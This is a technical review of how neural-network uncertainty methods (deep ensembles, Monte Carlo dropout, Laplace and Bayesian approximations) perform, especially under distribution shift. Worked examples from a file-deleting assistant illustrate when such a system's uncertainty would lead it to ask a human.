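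Architecture can also make ensemble members agree. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied networks for data such as road maps and molecules, where each prediction uses information from neighbouring points. In one test, the networks predicted traffic speeds on stretches of road without measurements. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere, and its forecasts scored worse than a baseline that gave every location the same average and margin of error. A Gaussian process, the kind of model in the risotto example, gave higher uncertainty farther from the measurements and scored best.

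On the classification tasks Vieira and colleagues studied, an ensemble gave the correct answers less than 1% more probability than a single network did, compared with roughly 20% in well-known experiments on images. The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. The researchers attribute this to the mixing of information between neighbours, which makes predictions smooth. If the members all match the known points and their predictions can change only gradually in between, they have little room to differ. When the researchers deliberately shifted the test data, errors grew but the gain stayed below 3%.

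A shared starting point reduces disagreement further. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) had small language models share the first part of their training, then continue separately on differently ordered data. The more training two models shared, the less they disagreed at the end. Sharing a fraction s of training reduced disagreement by a proportion of about 0.857 × s^0.445 relative to fully independent models. Sharing half of training reduces disagreement by about 63%, and sharing 90% would reduce it by about 82%.

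Developers usually go further than this because training a large language model several times is expensive. A cheaper alternative is a LoRA ensemble, which keeps one pretrained model fixed and trains several small add-ons to it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues built pairs this way from models that had finished 62.5% of their training. These pairs disagreed two to four times less than pairs that continued training all their weights from the same point. Combined with the formula above, that leaves roughly a tenth of the disagreement between independent models. This matters for networks that learn human preferences, because their developers commonly start from a single pretrained language model.

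### Disagreement shrinks as networks grow

Ensemble members may disagree less when they are large, even if they are fully independent. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) begins with a case where this must happen. If someone sorts many trained networks into groups and treats each group's average as one ensemble member, the disagreement between members falls to zero as the groups grow, because every average approaches the same value. The individual networks still disagree as much as before, but comparing the group averages misses the disagreement within each group.

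Kirsch showed this with 24 image classifiers trained on the animal-and-vehicle photos. He arranged them first as 24 single networks, then as 12 pairs, and so on up to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them on images of house numbers shrank steadily, and it distinguished these images from familiar photos slightly less well.

He hypothesizes that a wide network behaves like such a group because each of its layers averages over many units. Repeating an experiment by Mohammed Fellaji and Frédéric Pennerath, he trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and increased their width up to 128-fold. Accuracy on digits stayed between 98% and 99%. Average disagreement fell from 0.040 to 0.010 on new digits and from 0.228 to 0.110 on pictures of clothing. The networks were trained only on digits, so the lower disagreement on clothing did not come from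 learning more about clothing.

The effect on deference depends on how the system sets its threshold. If it asks a human whenever disagreement exceeds 0.15, the average picture of clothing leads to a question with the narrowest networks but not with the widest. Disagreement still ranked inputs well. Its AUROC, the probability that a random picture of clothing has a higher score than a random digit, rose from 0.824 with the narrowest networks to 0.848 with the widest. The average clothing picture produced about six times as much disagreement as the average digit in the narrow networks, and more than eleven times as much in the wide ones. Resetting the threshold for each new network would therefore avoid the problem here, but keeping the old threshold after an upgrade would produce a system that seldom asks. The good ranking may not carry over to harder images, since Fellaji and Pennerath found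 that detection got much worse in similar ensembles trained on the animal-and-vehicle photos.

Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement by extracting ten smaller networks from a single wide digit network. He chose subsets of its weights that were as different as possible while still classifying the training digits well. The smaller networks disagreed nearly as much as ten wide networks trained separately, but they were worse at detecting clothing than the original network's entropy. Kirsch calls his results on larger image models mixed but promising. He does not claim to have shown that internal averaging causes the collapse.

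Later measurements on language models suggest a slower decline. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made 72 comparisons between public models of similar size. Their fitted trends imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by 24% to 37%, and reduces the error that remains after averaging the models' predictions by 42% to 53%. Disagreement therefore makes up a growing share of the models' avoidable error, the opposite of what the word "collapse" suggests. The size of that share depends on an estimate of how predictable text is in principle, which nobody knows precisely. Disagreement could be several times higher on specialised text, such as chess games and formal proofs, than on ordinary prose.

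These results are compatible with Kirsch's. Disagreement on familiar material should shrink as models improve, and the language-model study mostly measures this. But a deferral rule depends on disagreement staying high on material the models handle badly, and Kirsch's results on clothing pictures show that it can shrink there too.

### What disagreement reveals, and how to get more of it

Kirsch explains that random starting points and noise in training lead networks to different solutions, each consistent with the data, so an ensemble is a rough sample of the explanations that the data leave open. A single network gives only one of these explanations. In the file assistant example, if even one of the five members had learned to look for installers, it would have predicted that the photographs should be kept, and that disagreement would have been a reason to ask before deleting them.

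Disagreement is also informative in a way that agreement isn't. If two members give different probabilities for the same event, at least one of them is wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make this exact. They measure loss, the penalty that a model pays for giving low probability to what actually happens, and show that

average avoidable loss of the members = disagreement + avoidable loss of the ensemble

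In this equation, disagreement is the amount by which averaging the members' predictions lowers the loss. The last term cannot be negative, so disagreement never exceeds the members' average avoidable loss. Disagreement can be far smaller than that loss, because the last term contains every error that all members share, including errors that no network of that size could avoid. Large disagreement is therefore good evidence that the members are missing something, but when they agree, they may all be right or may all have made the same mistake.

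The weakness of ensembles is shared error, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried training language models with a penalty for agreement. Disagreement rose at every model size, but the individual models got worse, which largely cancelled the benefit of averaging them. The researchers call the penalty pointless. The failure makes sense, because members that already fit their training data well can differ on it only by fitting it worse.

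A more promising idea is to make ensemble members agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. Kirsch compares his method to *Diversify and Disambiguate*, a 2022 paper by Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn. The paper trains several predictors to fit the labelled examples but give different answers on unlabelled examples from the new setting. A little extra information, such as a few new labels, then shows which predictor to trust.

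For the file assistant, the unlabelled examples would be a new user's folders, some of them old but without installers. One predictor could use age and another the presence of installers, both without error on the records, and they would disagree about the old photographs. That disagreement is a good reason to ask the user, and her answer would settle the same question for many other folders.

This kind of training makes the networks disagree where the data support more than one answer, which ordinary ensembles do only by luck. But it can also make them disagree about cases that are not really in doubt, since some far-fetched rule will usually fit the labelled examples too, and the human then gets a needless question about each such case. It also requires examples of the new situation in advance. These need no labels, so they are easy to collect when an assistant moves to a new user's files,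 but there are none for a situation that nobody foresaw.

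## Monte Carlo dropout and other approximations to Bayesian inference

An ensemble contains a handful of the explanations that fit the training data, and the accidents of training decide which ones. Bayesian inference would use all of them and weight each by its probability. It starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the network's weights before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each setting of the weights by the probability that this setting gives to the training data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The outcome is called the posterior. To predict an answer y for an input x, one averages the predictions of every setting w, weighted by its posterior probability given the data D:

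p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In the file assistant's case, suppose only two rules are possible, "delete old folders" and "delete folders full of installers". Both fit the records perfectly, so the data don't change their relative probability from the prior. If the prior favoured the age rule by three to one, the assistant gives a folder of old photographs a 75% chance of being clutter. With the payoffs used earlier (10 for deleting clutter and −50 for deleting something treasured), its incentive to ask is 7.5. An assistant that had learned only the age rule would have no incentive to ask.

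For a real network, this integral runs over millions of weights and has no exact solution, so researchers estimate it by sampling. The most accurate practical method is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle moving over a surface defined by the posterior probability and records its positions. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran it on 512 specialised chips. For one modest image classifier, it took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. They used it as a research tool and do not recommend it for practical use. Everyday methods replace the posterior with something much simpler.

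### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from memorising their training data. At each training step, the computer switches off a random selection of units, so the network can't rely on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on and using the resulting variation as an uncertainty estimate:

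1. Train the network with dropout and a penalty on large weights.
2. For a new input, draw a random mask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps some units and sets the others to zero.
3. Run the input through the masked network and record the answer.
4. Repeat with fresh masks, and use the average answer as the prediction.
5. Take the variance of the answers, plus a constant for noise in the data, as the uncertainty.

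The method needs no extra training, and the passes can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani suggest uses that amount to deference, such as a post office system that hands a letter to a person when its reading of the postcode is uncertain. In one test, they trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and had them make predictions far beyond the range of that data. The predictions were nonsensical with or without the repeated passes, but the passes showed that they were uncertain.

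Gal and Ghahramani justify the method by treating the randomly masked weights as a probability distribution. They show that ordinary dropout training, with suitable settings, approximately minimises the distance between this distribution and the posterior of a probabilistic model called a deep Gaussian process. Each masked pass is then a sample from an approximate posterior. However, even the closest distribution that dropout can produce may be a poor match for the true posterior.

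### What the spread measures

The spread of the answers depends on the dropout rate, which the designer usually chooses. Suppose a network predicts an action's value by adding the contributions of four units, 4, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 10. Dropout removes each unit with probability q and scales up the survivors to keep the average at 10. The variance is then q/(1 − q) times 30, the sum of the squared contributions. A 10% rate gives a variance of 3.3 and a 50% rate gives 30. In the off-switch game with β = 1, the robot asks when the variance exceeds twice the mean, or 20 here. With the same weights, it therefore acts if q is below 40% and asks if q is above 40%, although q carries no information about what the human wants.

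More evidence need not reduce the spread either. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that duplicating the whole training set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because training minimises the average loss per example plus a fixed penalty, and copying every example changes neither. By contrast, taking a hundred times as many independent measurements of a quantity can cut the standard error of the estimate tenfold.

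Osband and colleagues call their lemma somewhat contrived, and the problem it describes has partial remedies. Gal and Ghahramani's formula implies that the weight penalty should shrink as the data grow, and later methods learn the dropout rate from the data. But with a fixed rate and penalty, an assistant that has seen ten folders produces the same spread as one that has seen the same pattern a hundred times over. A threshold that suits one will make the other ask too often or too rarely.

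### Gaps between clusters of data

Dropout is one form of variational inference, which chooses a simple family of distributions and finds the member closest to the posterior. Another common form, mean-field variational inference, gives each weight its own independent bell curve. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) found that both forms can be far too confident in the gaps between groups of training examples.

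In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, if dropout applies to the hidden units but not to the inputs, the output's variance between two points never exceeds the larger of the variances at those points. Each hidden unit computes a linear function of the input and passes on the positive part. It adds to the output's variance the square of that positive part, multiplied by the variance of its outgoing weight. Each unit's contribution is convex along any straight line of inputs, so their sum is also convex and is largest at one end of the segment between the two points.

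If the assistant's records contain only folders less than a year old or more than ten years old, and the variance is low for both groups, it will be low for an otherwise similar five-year-old folder too. No choice of weights or dropout rate can prevent this. Foong and colleagues prove a related limit for the mean-field method along certain lines in input space. Long Monte Carlo sampling from the same kind of network gave much higher uncertainty in the gap between groups of data, so the approximation causes the problem.

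Networks with two or more hidden layers can in principle represent any pattern of uncertainty under either approximation. In the experiments, however, training did not find the right pattern. The standard deviation in the gap between clusters was often about ten times too small, and extra layers didn't help. When training started from settings that had the correct uncertainty in the gap, it removed that uncertainty.

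One of their experiments closely resembles deciding when to ask a human. Each method began with five labelled records from a dataset about naval propulsion, then requested 50 more labels one at a time, each for the record it was most uncertain about. The researchers compared its final prediction error with the error from choosing records at random. The Gaussian process in the table is the exact Bayesian answer for an infinitely wide network. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

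| Method | One hidden layer: most uncertain | One hidden layer: random | Four hidden layers: most uncertain | Four hidden layers: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With exact uncertainty, asking about the most uncertain cases led to a third of the error that asking about random cases did. With the approximations, this strategy did much worse than random selection in the shallow networks and hardly better than random in the deep ones. The mean-field method never selected cases from many of the clusters near the centre of the data.

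### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation, an older approach, keeps the trained network and fits a bell curve around its weights. Training with a penalty on large weights finds a peak of the posterior, and the method measures how sharply the posterior falls away from that peak in each direction. The curve is narrow in directions where the fall is sharp, because the data constrain the weights tightly there. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a linearised version handles gaps between clusters of data far better than the mean-field method, although it is harder to scale up.

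Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, applied the approximation to the last layer only. That layer turns the network's internal features into a score. If the score has mean m and standard deviation s, the confidence of a two-class network is approximately

1 / (1 + exp(−|m| / √(1 + πs²/8)))

An ordinary ReLU network becomes certain far from the data because m keeps growing. Here s grows at the same rate, so the fraction in the formula levels off and confidence approaches a limit, which is lower when the bell curve is wider. If an input moves outwards so that m = 2α and s = α, confidence approaches 96%. If s = 4α instead, it approaches 69%.

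Kristiadi and colleagues tested the last-layer method on noise images scaled up a hundredfold. Ordinary two-class networks were about 99% to 100% confident on average, and the method reduced their average confidence to between 51% and 68%. It doesn't change which class the network chooses, and it adds little time to each prediction.

The theorem covers only two classes, and the ceiling it puts on confidence can be high. On noise scaled up 2,000-fold, the last-layer method reduced the ten-class animal-and-vehicle network's confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but the digit network remained 99.9% confident. Applying a more detailed version of the method to all the digit network's layers reduced its confidence to 55.6%. Confidence fell less on ordinary unfamiliar images. The animal-and-vehicle network's confidence on house numbers fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, but its AUROC rose only from 0.958 to 0.964,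 because confidence on familiar photos fell as well. The researchers had also set the width of the bell curve using noise images, so the network had some help in recognising noise.

### Distance from the training data

Some methods keep a single network and estimate uncertainty from how far an input lies from the training examples. They usually measure distance between features, the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, because raw distances between images or documents are a poor measure of similarity. Deep kernel learning puts a Gaussian process on top of these features. The Gaussian process uses a kernel, a function that sets how strongly two inputs inform each other. With a suitable kernel, uncertainty is low near the features of training examples and rises farther away.

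This works only if unfamiliar inputs get unfamiliar features. Training rewards a network for separating the classes but doesn't require it to preserve other differences. If the file assistant's network learns only to measure age, a folder of old photographs gets the same features as a folder of old installers, so the method treats the photographs as familiar. Researchers call this feature collapse. A better Gaussian process can't fix it, because the features it receives no longer contain the difference.

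Kristiadi and colleagues' results for deep kernel learning fit this explanation, although they did not test it. The method was much less confident than an ordinary network on heavily scaled noise. But after training on photos of a hundred kinds of object, it was 72.7% confident on house numbers, while the ordinary network was 53.5% confident. Deep kernel learning's confidence on new photos of the familiar kinds was 80.5%. Its AUROC was 0.631, against 0.788 for the ordinary network.

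Designers can reduce feature collapse by constraining each layer so that inputs that are far apart stay far apart. The network then keeps differences that don't matter as well as those that do, because the distance between inputs may not reflect how important their differences are. A photograph shifted slightly to one side may be far from the original in pixel distance, while two folders may differ only by one file that is the only copy of a will.

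### When more exact inference does worse

Even long Monte Carlo sampling, which approximates Bayesian inference more closely, does not fix the problem. Izmailov, Vikram and their co-workers found that it gave better predictions on familiar images than an ensemble of 50 networks. It also separated familiar photos from house numbers slightly better than the ensemble (AUROC 0.881 against 0.853), but two methods built for novelty detection scored 0.967 and 0.991. On photos with added noise, blur and similar damage, it was the worst method they tried, both in accuracy and on a score that penalises confident mistakes.

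*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) tests near-exact Bayesian sampling under covariate shift, a change in the inputs that leaves the correct answer for each input the same. On undamaged photos, sampling was over five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network. On photos that had lost most of their detail, sampling was right 44% of the time and the ordinary network 69%.

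Their simplest example is a set of handwritten digit images whose corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. The weights attached to those pixels have no effect on any training example, so their posterior is the same as their prior, and every sampled network has random weights there. If a damaged image has a bright corner, those weights add random values to the network's computation. By contrast, ordinary training shrinks unused weights to zero, so the network ignores the corner. Izmailov and colleagues prove that sampled networks have the same problem whenever some combination of features never varies across the training inputs.

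Deep ensembles avoid this problem because each member is trained in the ordinary way, and Monte Carlo dropout avoids it because its training is similar enough. To address the problem in exact inference, the researchers use a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. With this prior, the sampled posterior was competitive with ensembles on many, but not all, kinds of damage.

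Ignoring a feature that was unused in training is right when it changes because an image is damaged, but it can be wrong when the change matters. Suppose the assistant's records have a marker for shared folders, but no folder in them was ever shared. Ordinary training sets the marker's weight to zero, so a shared folder gets the same predicted value as a private one, say 4. In a simple linear model, exact inference would leave the weight at its prior, a bell curve centred on zero. If that prior has a standard deviation of 3, the variance for a shared folder is at least 9, above the threshold of 8, so the assistant asks. If the standard deviation is 2 and nothing else is uncertain, the variance is 4 and the assistant acts. It would also act with the repaired prior. The random weights that ruin accuracy on damaged images therefore help with deference here only if the prior is wide enough.

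### The prior over functions

In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue that exact Bayesian inference gives no general guarantee of uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. They imagine a learner that considers only two functions, which differ on every input. Once the data show which one is correct, the learner has no uncertainty left, even about inputs unlike any it has seen.

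Gaussian process inference is exact, so two Gaussian processes given the same data can differ in their uncertainty only because of their priors. Suppose the data are a single noise-free observation. If the prior makes values at nearby inputs similar and values at distant inputs unrelated, the variance rises with distance d from the observation as 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades. At a distance of 2ℓ, the variance is back to 98% of its value before the observation. If the prior instead allows only straight lines through the origin, the same observation fixes the slope and the variance is zero everywhere.

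In a neural network, the architecture and the prior over weights together determine which functions are likely. Very wide networks behave like Gaussian processes, and D'Angelo and Henning used this to calculate the results of exact inference for common architectures. For ReLU networks, how strongly data at one input affects predictions at another depends on the inputs' magnitudes and the angle between them, not simply on their distance. The resulting uncertainty did not follow where the training data lay, and long sampling of ordinary-sized networks gave similar results. This is compatible with Foong and colleagues' finding that exact inference gives higher uncertainty between two clusters of data, since uncertainty can rise in one gap without tracking distance from the data in every direction.

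A prior can make a network unsure far from its data by assuming that what is true near the data is a poor guide to what is true elsewhere, but that assumption also stops the network from generalising. D'Angelo and Henning suggest that this trade-off may make Bayesian neural networks undesirable for detecting novelty in practice. With such a prior, an assistant that defers to humans when unsure would ask about some unfamiliar cases that it could have worked out for itself.

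Osband and colleagues propose a way to add a prior to an ensemble with little extra computation. They give each member a second network with fixed random weights, and train the member so that the sum of the two outputs fits the data. The members agree on the training examples but behave differently elsewhere because their random networks differ. For linear models with bell-curve noise, and with suitable noise added to the training data, the trained members are exact samples from the posterior. The method addresses a failure that the file assistant could easily have. If every folder in the records was one that people wanted deleted, ordinary members may all learn to predict "delete" for everything, whereas the random networks would make them differ on folders unlike those in the records.

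*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026), also about reinforcement learning, puts the prior on the data instead of the weights. In effect, the designer mixes the real examples with imagined ones from a distribution of their choosing. With no imagined examples, the method reduces to the Bayesian bootstrap, an older technique that only reweights the real examples at random. For the file assistant, reweighting would make no difference if every record were labeled "delete". Adding a few imagined folders that people wanted to keep would make a difference, but the designer would have to imagine the right kind of folder.

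## How uncertainty estimates change as inputs drift from the training data

Random noise and images of house numbers are very different from the photos used to train a classifier of animals and vehicles. Deployed systems more often meet inputs that differ less from their training data, such as a photo taken in fog or the files of a new user with slightly different habits. Researchers study this gradual drift by changing inputs in steps and comparing a network's confidence with its accuracy at each step. If confidence falls as fast as accuracy, a system that asks for help when its confidence is low will keep asking at the right times.

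### The 2019 comparison

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) set the pattern for tests of uncertainty under drift. It compared seven methods. The simplest was the softmax confidence of a plain network. Temperature scaling divides that network's scores by a constant chosen on held-out familiar data. The others were Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, mean-field variational inference, and two versions that need less computation because they apply dropout or mean-field inference only to the last layer.

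The researchers trained networks on several kinds of data and then shifted each kind. They rotated handwritten digits and moved them sideways. They degraded the animal-and-vehicle and ImageNet photos in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. They trained a text classifier on posts from ten online discussion groups, then tested it on posts from ten other groups and on sentences from an unrelated collection. They trained networks to predict advert clicks from 37 million records, then replaced a growing share of the category codes with random ones.

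The researchers' main measure of calibration was expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy. If a network is 90% confident in a group of answers and 70% of them are correct, that group's gap is 0.20. A network could bring its ECE close to zero by ignoring its input and always stating the overall frequency of each class. They therefore also used the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the correct answer, which is best on average only when the network states the true probabilities.

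The table gives the median ECE across the shifted versions of each dataset, followed by the upper quartile.

| Method | Animal-and-vehicle photos | ImageNet | Advert clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
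| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |
| Mean-field | 0.064 / 0.187 | not reported | 0.254 / 0.254 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 / 0.292 | 0.071 / 0.123 | 0.100 / 0.136 |
| Last-layer mean-field | 0.135 / 0.275 | 0.106 / 0.148 | 0.127 / 0.162 |

Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates fell with increasing shift for every method. Good calibration on familiar data did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well on undamaged and lightly damaged photos, but dropout and ensembles overtook it as the damage grew. On the advert data, it did worse than the unmodified network, with a median Brier score of 0.391 against 0.385. Temperature scaling uses a constant fitted to the network's mistakes on familiar data, and the constant isn't updated when the network starts making more.

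Newer systems still have this weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained networks that classify satellite images. Under heavy cloud, temperature scaling left one network's expected calibration error almost unchanged, at 0.400 before and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped only partly, while replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence.

The methods ranked differently on the digits than on the other data. Mean-field inference was the least accurate method on ordinary digits, but it gave the best probabilities on strongly shifted ones and made the fewest highly confident mistakes. It was hard to get working on larger problems and did badly on the advert data. The last-layer methods, which are attractive because they need less computation, were less reliable than the versions applied to the whole network. On the discussion posts, they made more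 high-confidence errors than the plain network.

### How well ensembles hold up

Ensembles did best on most measures, and their lead widened as the shift grew. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Extra size did not explain the ensembles' advantage, since doubling the filters in a plain network did not improve its results under medium or heavy damage. On the discussion posts, only the ensemble was consistently less certain about posts from unfamiliar groups.

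Ensembles don't always become badly overconfident when the data shift. A method's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its expected calibration error (ECE). On three quarters of the damaged versions of ImageNet, the ensemble's ECE was at most 0.053, so its average confidence fell with its accuracy and stayed within about five percentage points of it. This doesn't contradict Hein and colleagues' theorem, which describes inputs much farther from the training data than a blurred photo.

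The ensemble's advantage had limits. On the advert data, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once the researchers had randomised more than 60% of the category codes. In a test on bacterial DNA that included bacteria absent from the training data, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the sequences to which it gave at least 90% confidence.

Ensembles are also poorly calibrated on the most heavily damaged photos. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested animal-and-vehicle classifiers on such photos, where an ensemble was right 57.5% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.206. Monte Carlo dropout's accuracy fell from 93.6% on undamaged photos to 57.8%, while its ECE rose from 0.021 to 0.251. If that gap is mostly overconfidence, dropout's average confidence fell by roughly ten points while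 its accuracy fell by 36, so its uncertainty rose only about a third as much as it should have.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* recommends comparing methods that use equal amounts of computation, because an ensemble of ten takes ten times as much training as one network. Ovadia and colleagues' doubled networks only partly meet this standard, since doubling a network's filters is not the same as giving a single model all the computation the ensemble uses.

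### Rain, fog and concrete mixers

Artificially damaged images may be a poor guide to the changes a system meets outdoors. In *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024) trained networks on street scenes from American cities to name the main object in an image and draw a box around it. They then tested the networks on German streets, Canadian winter driving, simulated rain and fog, and 438 "corner cases", which were familiar kinds of object in unfamiliar forms, such as concrete mixers and people sitting down.

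The following results are for naming objects with an ensemble of five copies of their most robust network.

| Test images | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar streets | 96.1% | 0.011 |
| Winter driving | 95.7% | 0.008 |
| Heavy fog | 84.2% | 0.024 |
| Heavy rain | 77.5% | 0.013 |
| Corner cases | 91.3% | 0.044 |

Heavy rain lowered the ensemble's accuracy by almost 19 points but hardly affected its calibration. Corner cases lowered accuracy by less than five points but quadrupled the ensemble's ECE. A likely reason is that rain blurs the features a network relies on, which lowers its confidence, while a concrete mixer photographed on a clear day has many sharp features that lead the network to a confident wrong answer. The comparison is rough because ECE tends to be too high on a set as small as 438 images. Still, the result is a bad sign for deference, because a change in what people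 want is more likely to come from an odd object in a clear picture than from bad weather.

The ensemble drew more accurate boxes than Monte Carlo dropout, but dropout better estimated how far off each box might be. On familiar streets, dropout's ECE for boxes was 0.171, against 0.299 for the ensemble. Dropout kept some of this lead under every shift except heavy rain, though it narrowed to 0.256 against 0.267 on objects that belonged to none of the training classes. A designer who chose the ensemble for its record on naming objects would therefore have had worse estimates of the error in their locations.

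### Ranking risky cases and setting the threshold

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe a system that can decline to answer as combining a score that orders cases from safest to riskiest with a threshold that sets where in that order the system stops answering. For deference to work after the data shift, the score must still rank risky cases above safe ones, and the threshold must still fall in the right place.

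Suppose the file assistant from earlier sections estimates the risk that a folder is something its owner treasures. The payoffs are the same as before, except that each question now reduces the payoff by 5 because it takes the owner's time and attention. The owner always answers correctly. Asking prevents an expected loss of 50 times the risk, so it is worthwhile when the risk is above 10%. The assistant's estimates are accurate for familiar users, but for a new user, who keeps family records in odd places, every actual risk is four times the reported one. Each row covers 100 folders.

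| Reported risk | Actual risk, familiar users | Actual risk, new user | Best choice, familiar users | Best choice, new user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 8% | Delete | Delete |
| 5% | 5% | 20% | Delete | Ask |
| 8% | 8% | 32% | Delete | Ask |
| 12% | 12% | 48% | Ask | Ask |

The rows are still in the correct order for the new user, and the ranking even looks better, with the AUROC for spotting treasured folders rising from 0.66 to 0.71. But if the system asks when the reported risk exceeds 10%, it still asks about only 100 folders and deletes the other 300, including 60 treasured ones, compared with 15 for the familiar users. Lowering the threshold to 2.5% would mean asking about 300 folders and losing 8 treasured ones.

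AUROC can't reveal that a network's reported risks are all too high or too low by the same factor, because multiplying every risk by the same number leaves AUROC unchanged. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) criticises AUROC and other ranking measures for ignoring the size of scores, which threshold decisions depend on. ECE doesn't measure how well a network ranks cases, so a network that gives every case the same average risk can be well calibrated but useless for choosing which cases to ask a human about.

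A misplaced threshold is the easier failure to repair. In the example, the new user would say that 48 of the 100 folders the assistant asked about were treasured, when the assistant expected 12. Designers who recorded these answers could lower the threshold, as long as the assistant was still asking some questions and the error was similar for the folders it deleted without asking.

A wrong ranking is harder to fix. If the treasured folders held old photographs and had a reported risk of 2%, the assistant would have to ask about nearly everything to save them. Rabanser and Papernot show that recalibration methods such as temperature scaling do little to fix the ranking, because they rescale the scores and rarely change their order.

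If a system always defers on the same share of cases, a shift in its inputs can make it give more wrong answers, even if it ranks cases perfectly by their risk of error. Suppose a network is right about 80% of cases and passes the riskiest 20% to a person. With perfect ranking, it gets all the others right. If a shift cuts its accuracy to 60% and it still passes on only 20%, at most 75% of the answers it gives itself can be correct.

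### Which of the two survives a real shift

*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark built from medical and shipping data. It tests a model's accuracy together with how well its uncertainty estimates rank its predictions by error. The benchmark replaces the model's predictions with the correct answers, starting with the most uncertain, and plots how quickly the error falls. The area under this curve is small if the model makes few errors or if its errors are concentrated among its most uncertain predictions.

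In the medical task, networks learned to outline multiple sclerosis lesions using brain scans from three French cities and one Dutch city. The hardest test used scans from Lausanne. The best ensemble's score for overlap with the experts' outlines fell from 71.4% to 59.5% on that test, and its area rose from 0.63 to 2.88. The area for a single network of the same design rose from 1.95 to 6.47.

The area depends on both segmentation accuracy and how well the uncertainty estimate ranks errors, so the clearest evidence about ranking comes from a method that improved ranking but reduced accuracy. On scans from Ljubljana, averaging several dropout passes lowered the overlap score from 48.4% to 44.7% but improved the area from 8.76 to 6.77, so the uncertainty estimate must have become better at locating errors.

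The shipping task was to predict a cargo ship's engine power from its speed, load and the weather. The shifted data differed in wind speed and in date, which matters because hull growth and sensor drift change the relationship over the years. An ensemble's typical error rose from 1,264 to 1,928 kilowatts on the shifted data. The researchers also used a physics simulation to generate every combination of conditions equally often, including ones that ships avoid. On the simulated data, the ensemble's errors were larger than those of a company's symbolic model (1,427 kilowatts against 1,204), but its area was smaller (4.20 against 4.41) because its uncertainty identified its worst predictions well enough to make up for the difference, at least if someone corrects them.

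These results support the hope that ranking survives moderate shifts. They do not test the threshold for deferring to a human, because the calculation does not use one, and Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not test acting on the uncertainty. Ovadia and colleagues' earlier advert data showed that good ranking does not guarantee a reliable threshold. The ensemble ranked adverts by their chance of a click better than the other methods at most levels of shift, but its calibration was only average.

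*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, using each to produce ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. On familiar data, the ranges from conformal methods, which adjust their width using held-out examples, contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under a severe shift, average coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value, fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give a range, with no consistent difference between methods. These shifts included predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data, and the remaining life of an engine with a new kind of fault.

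The ensembles in this study still gave higher uncertainty to predictions with larger errors, but their ranges were too narrow, as in the file assistant example. Gaussian processes sometimes reached full coverage, but only by giving ranges twice as wide as the entire spread of the true values, so a system that relied on them would ask a human about everything.

The remaining method, a form of conformal prediction that gives more weight to held-out examples resembling the new data, could abstain, and did so on 85% of the severely shifted cases. When it gave a range, the range contained the true value close to 95% of the time overall but only 67% of the time on the concrete data. The method also cannot detect when the correct answer changes for inputs that look the same as before.

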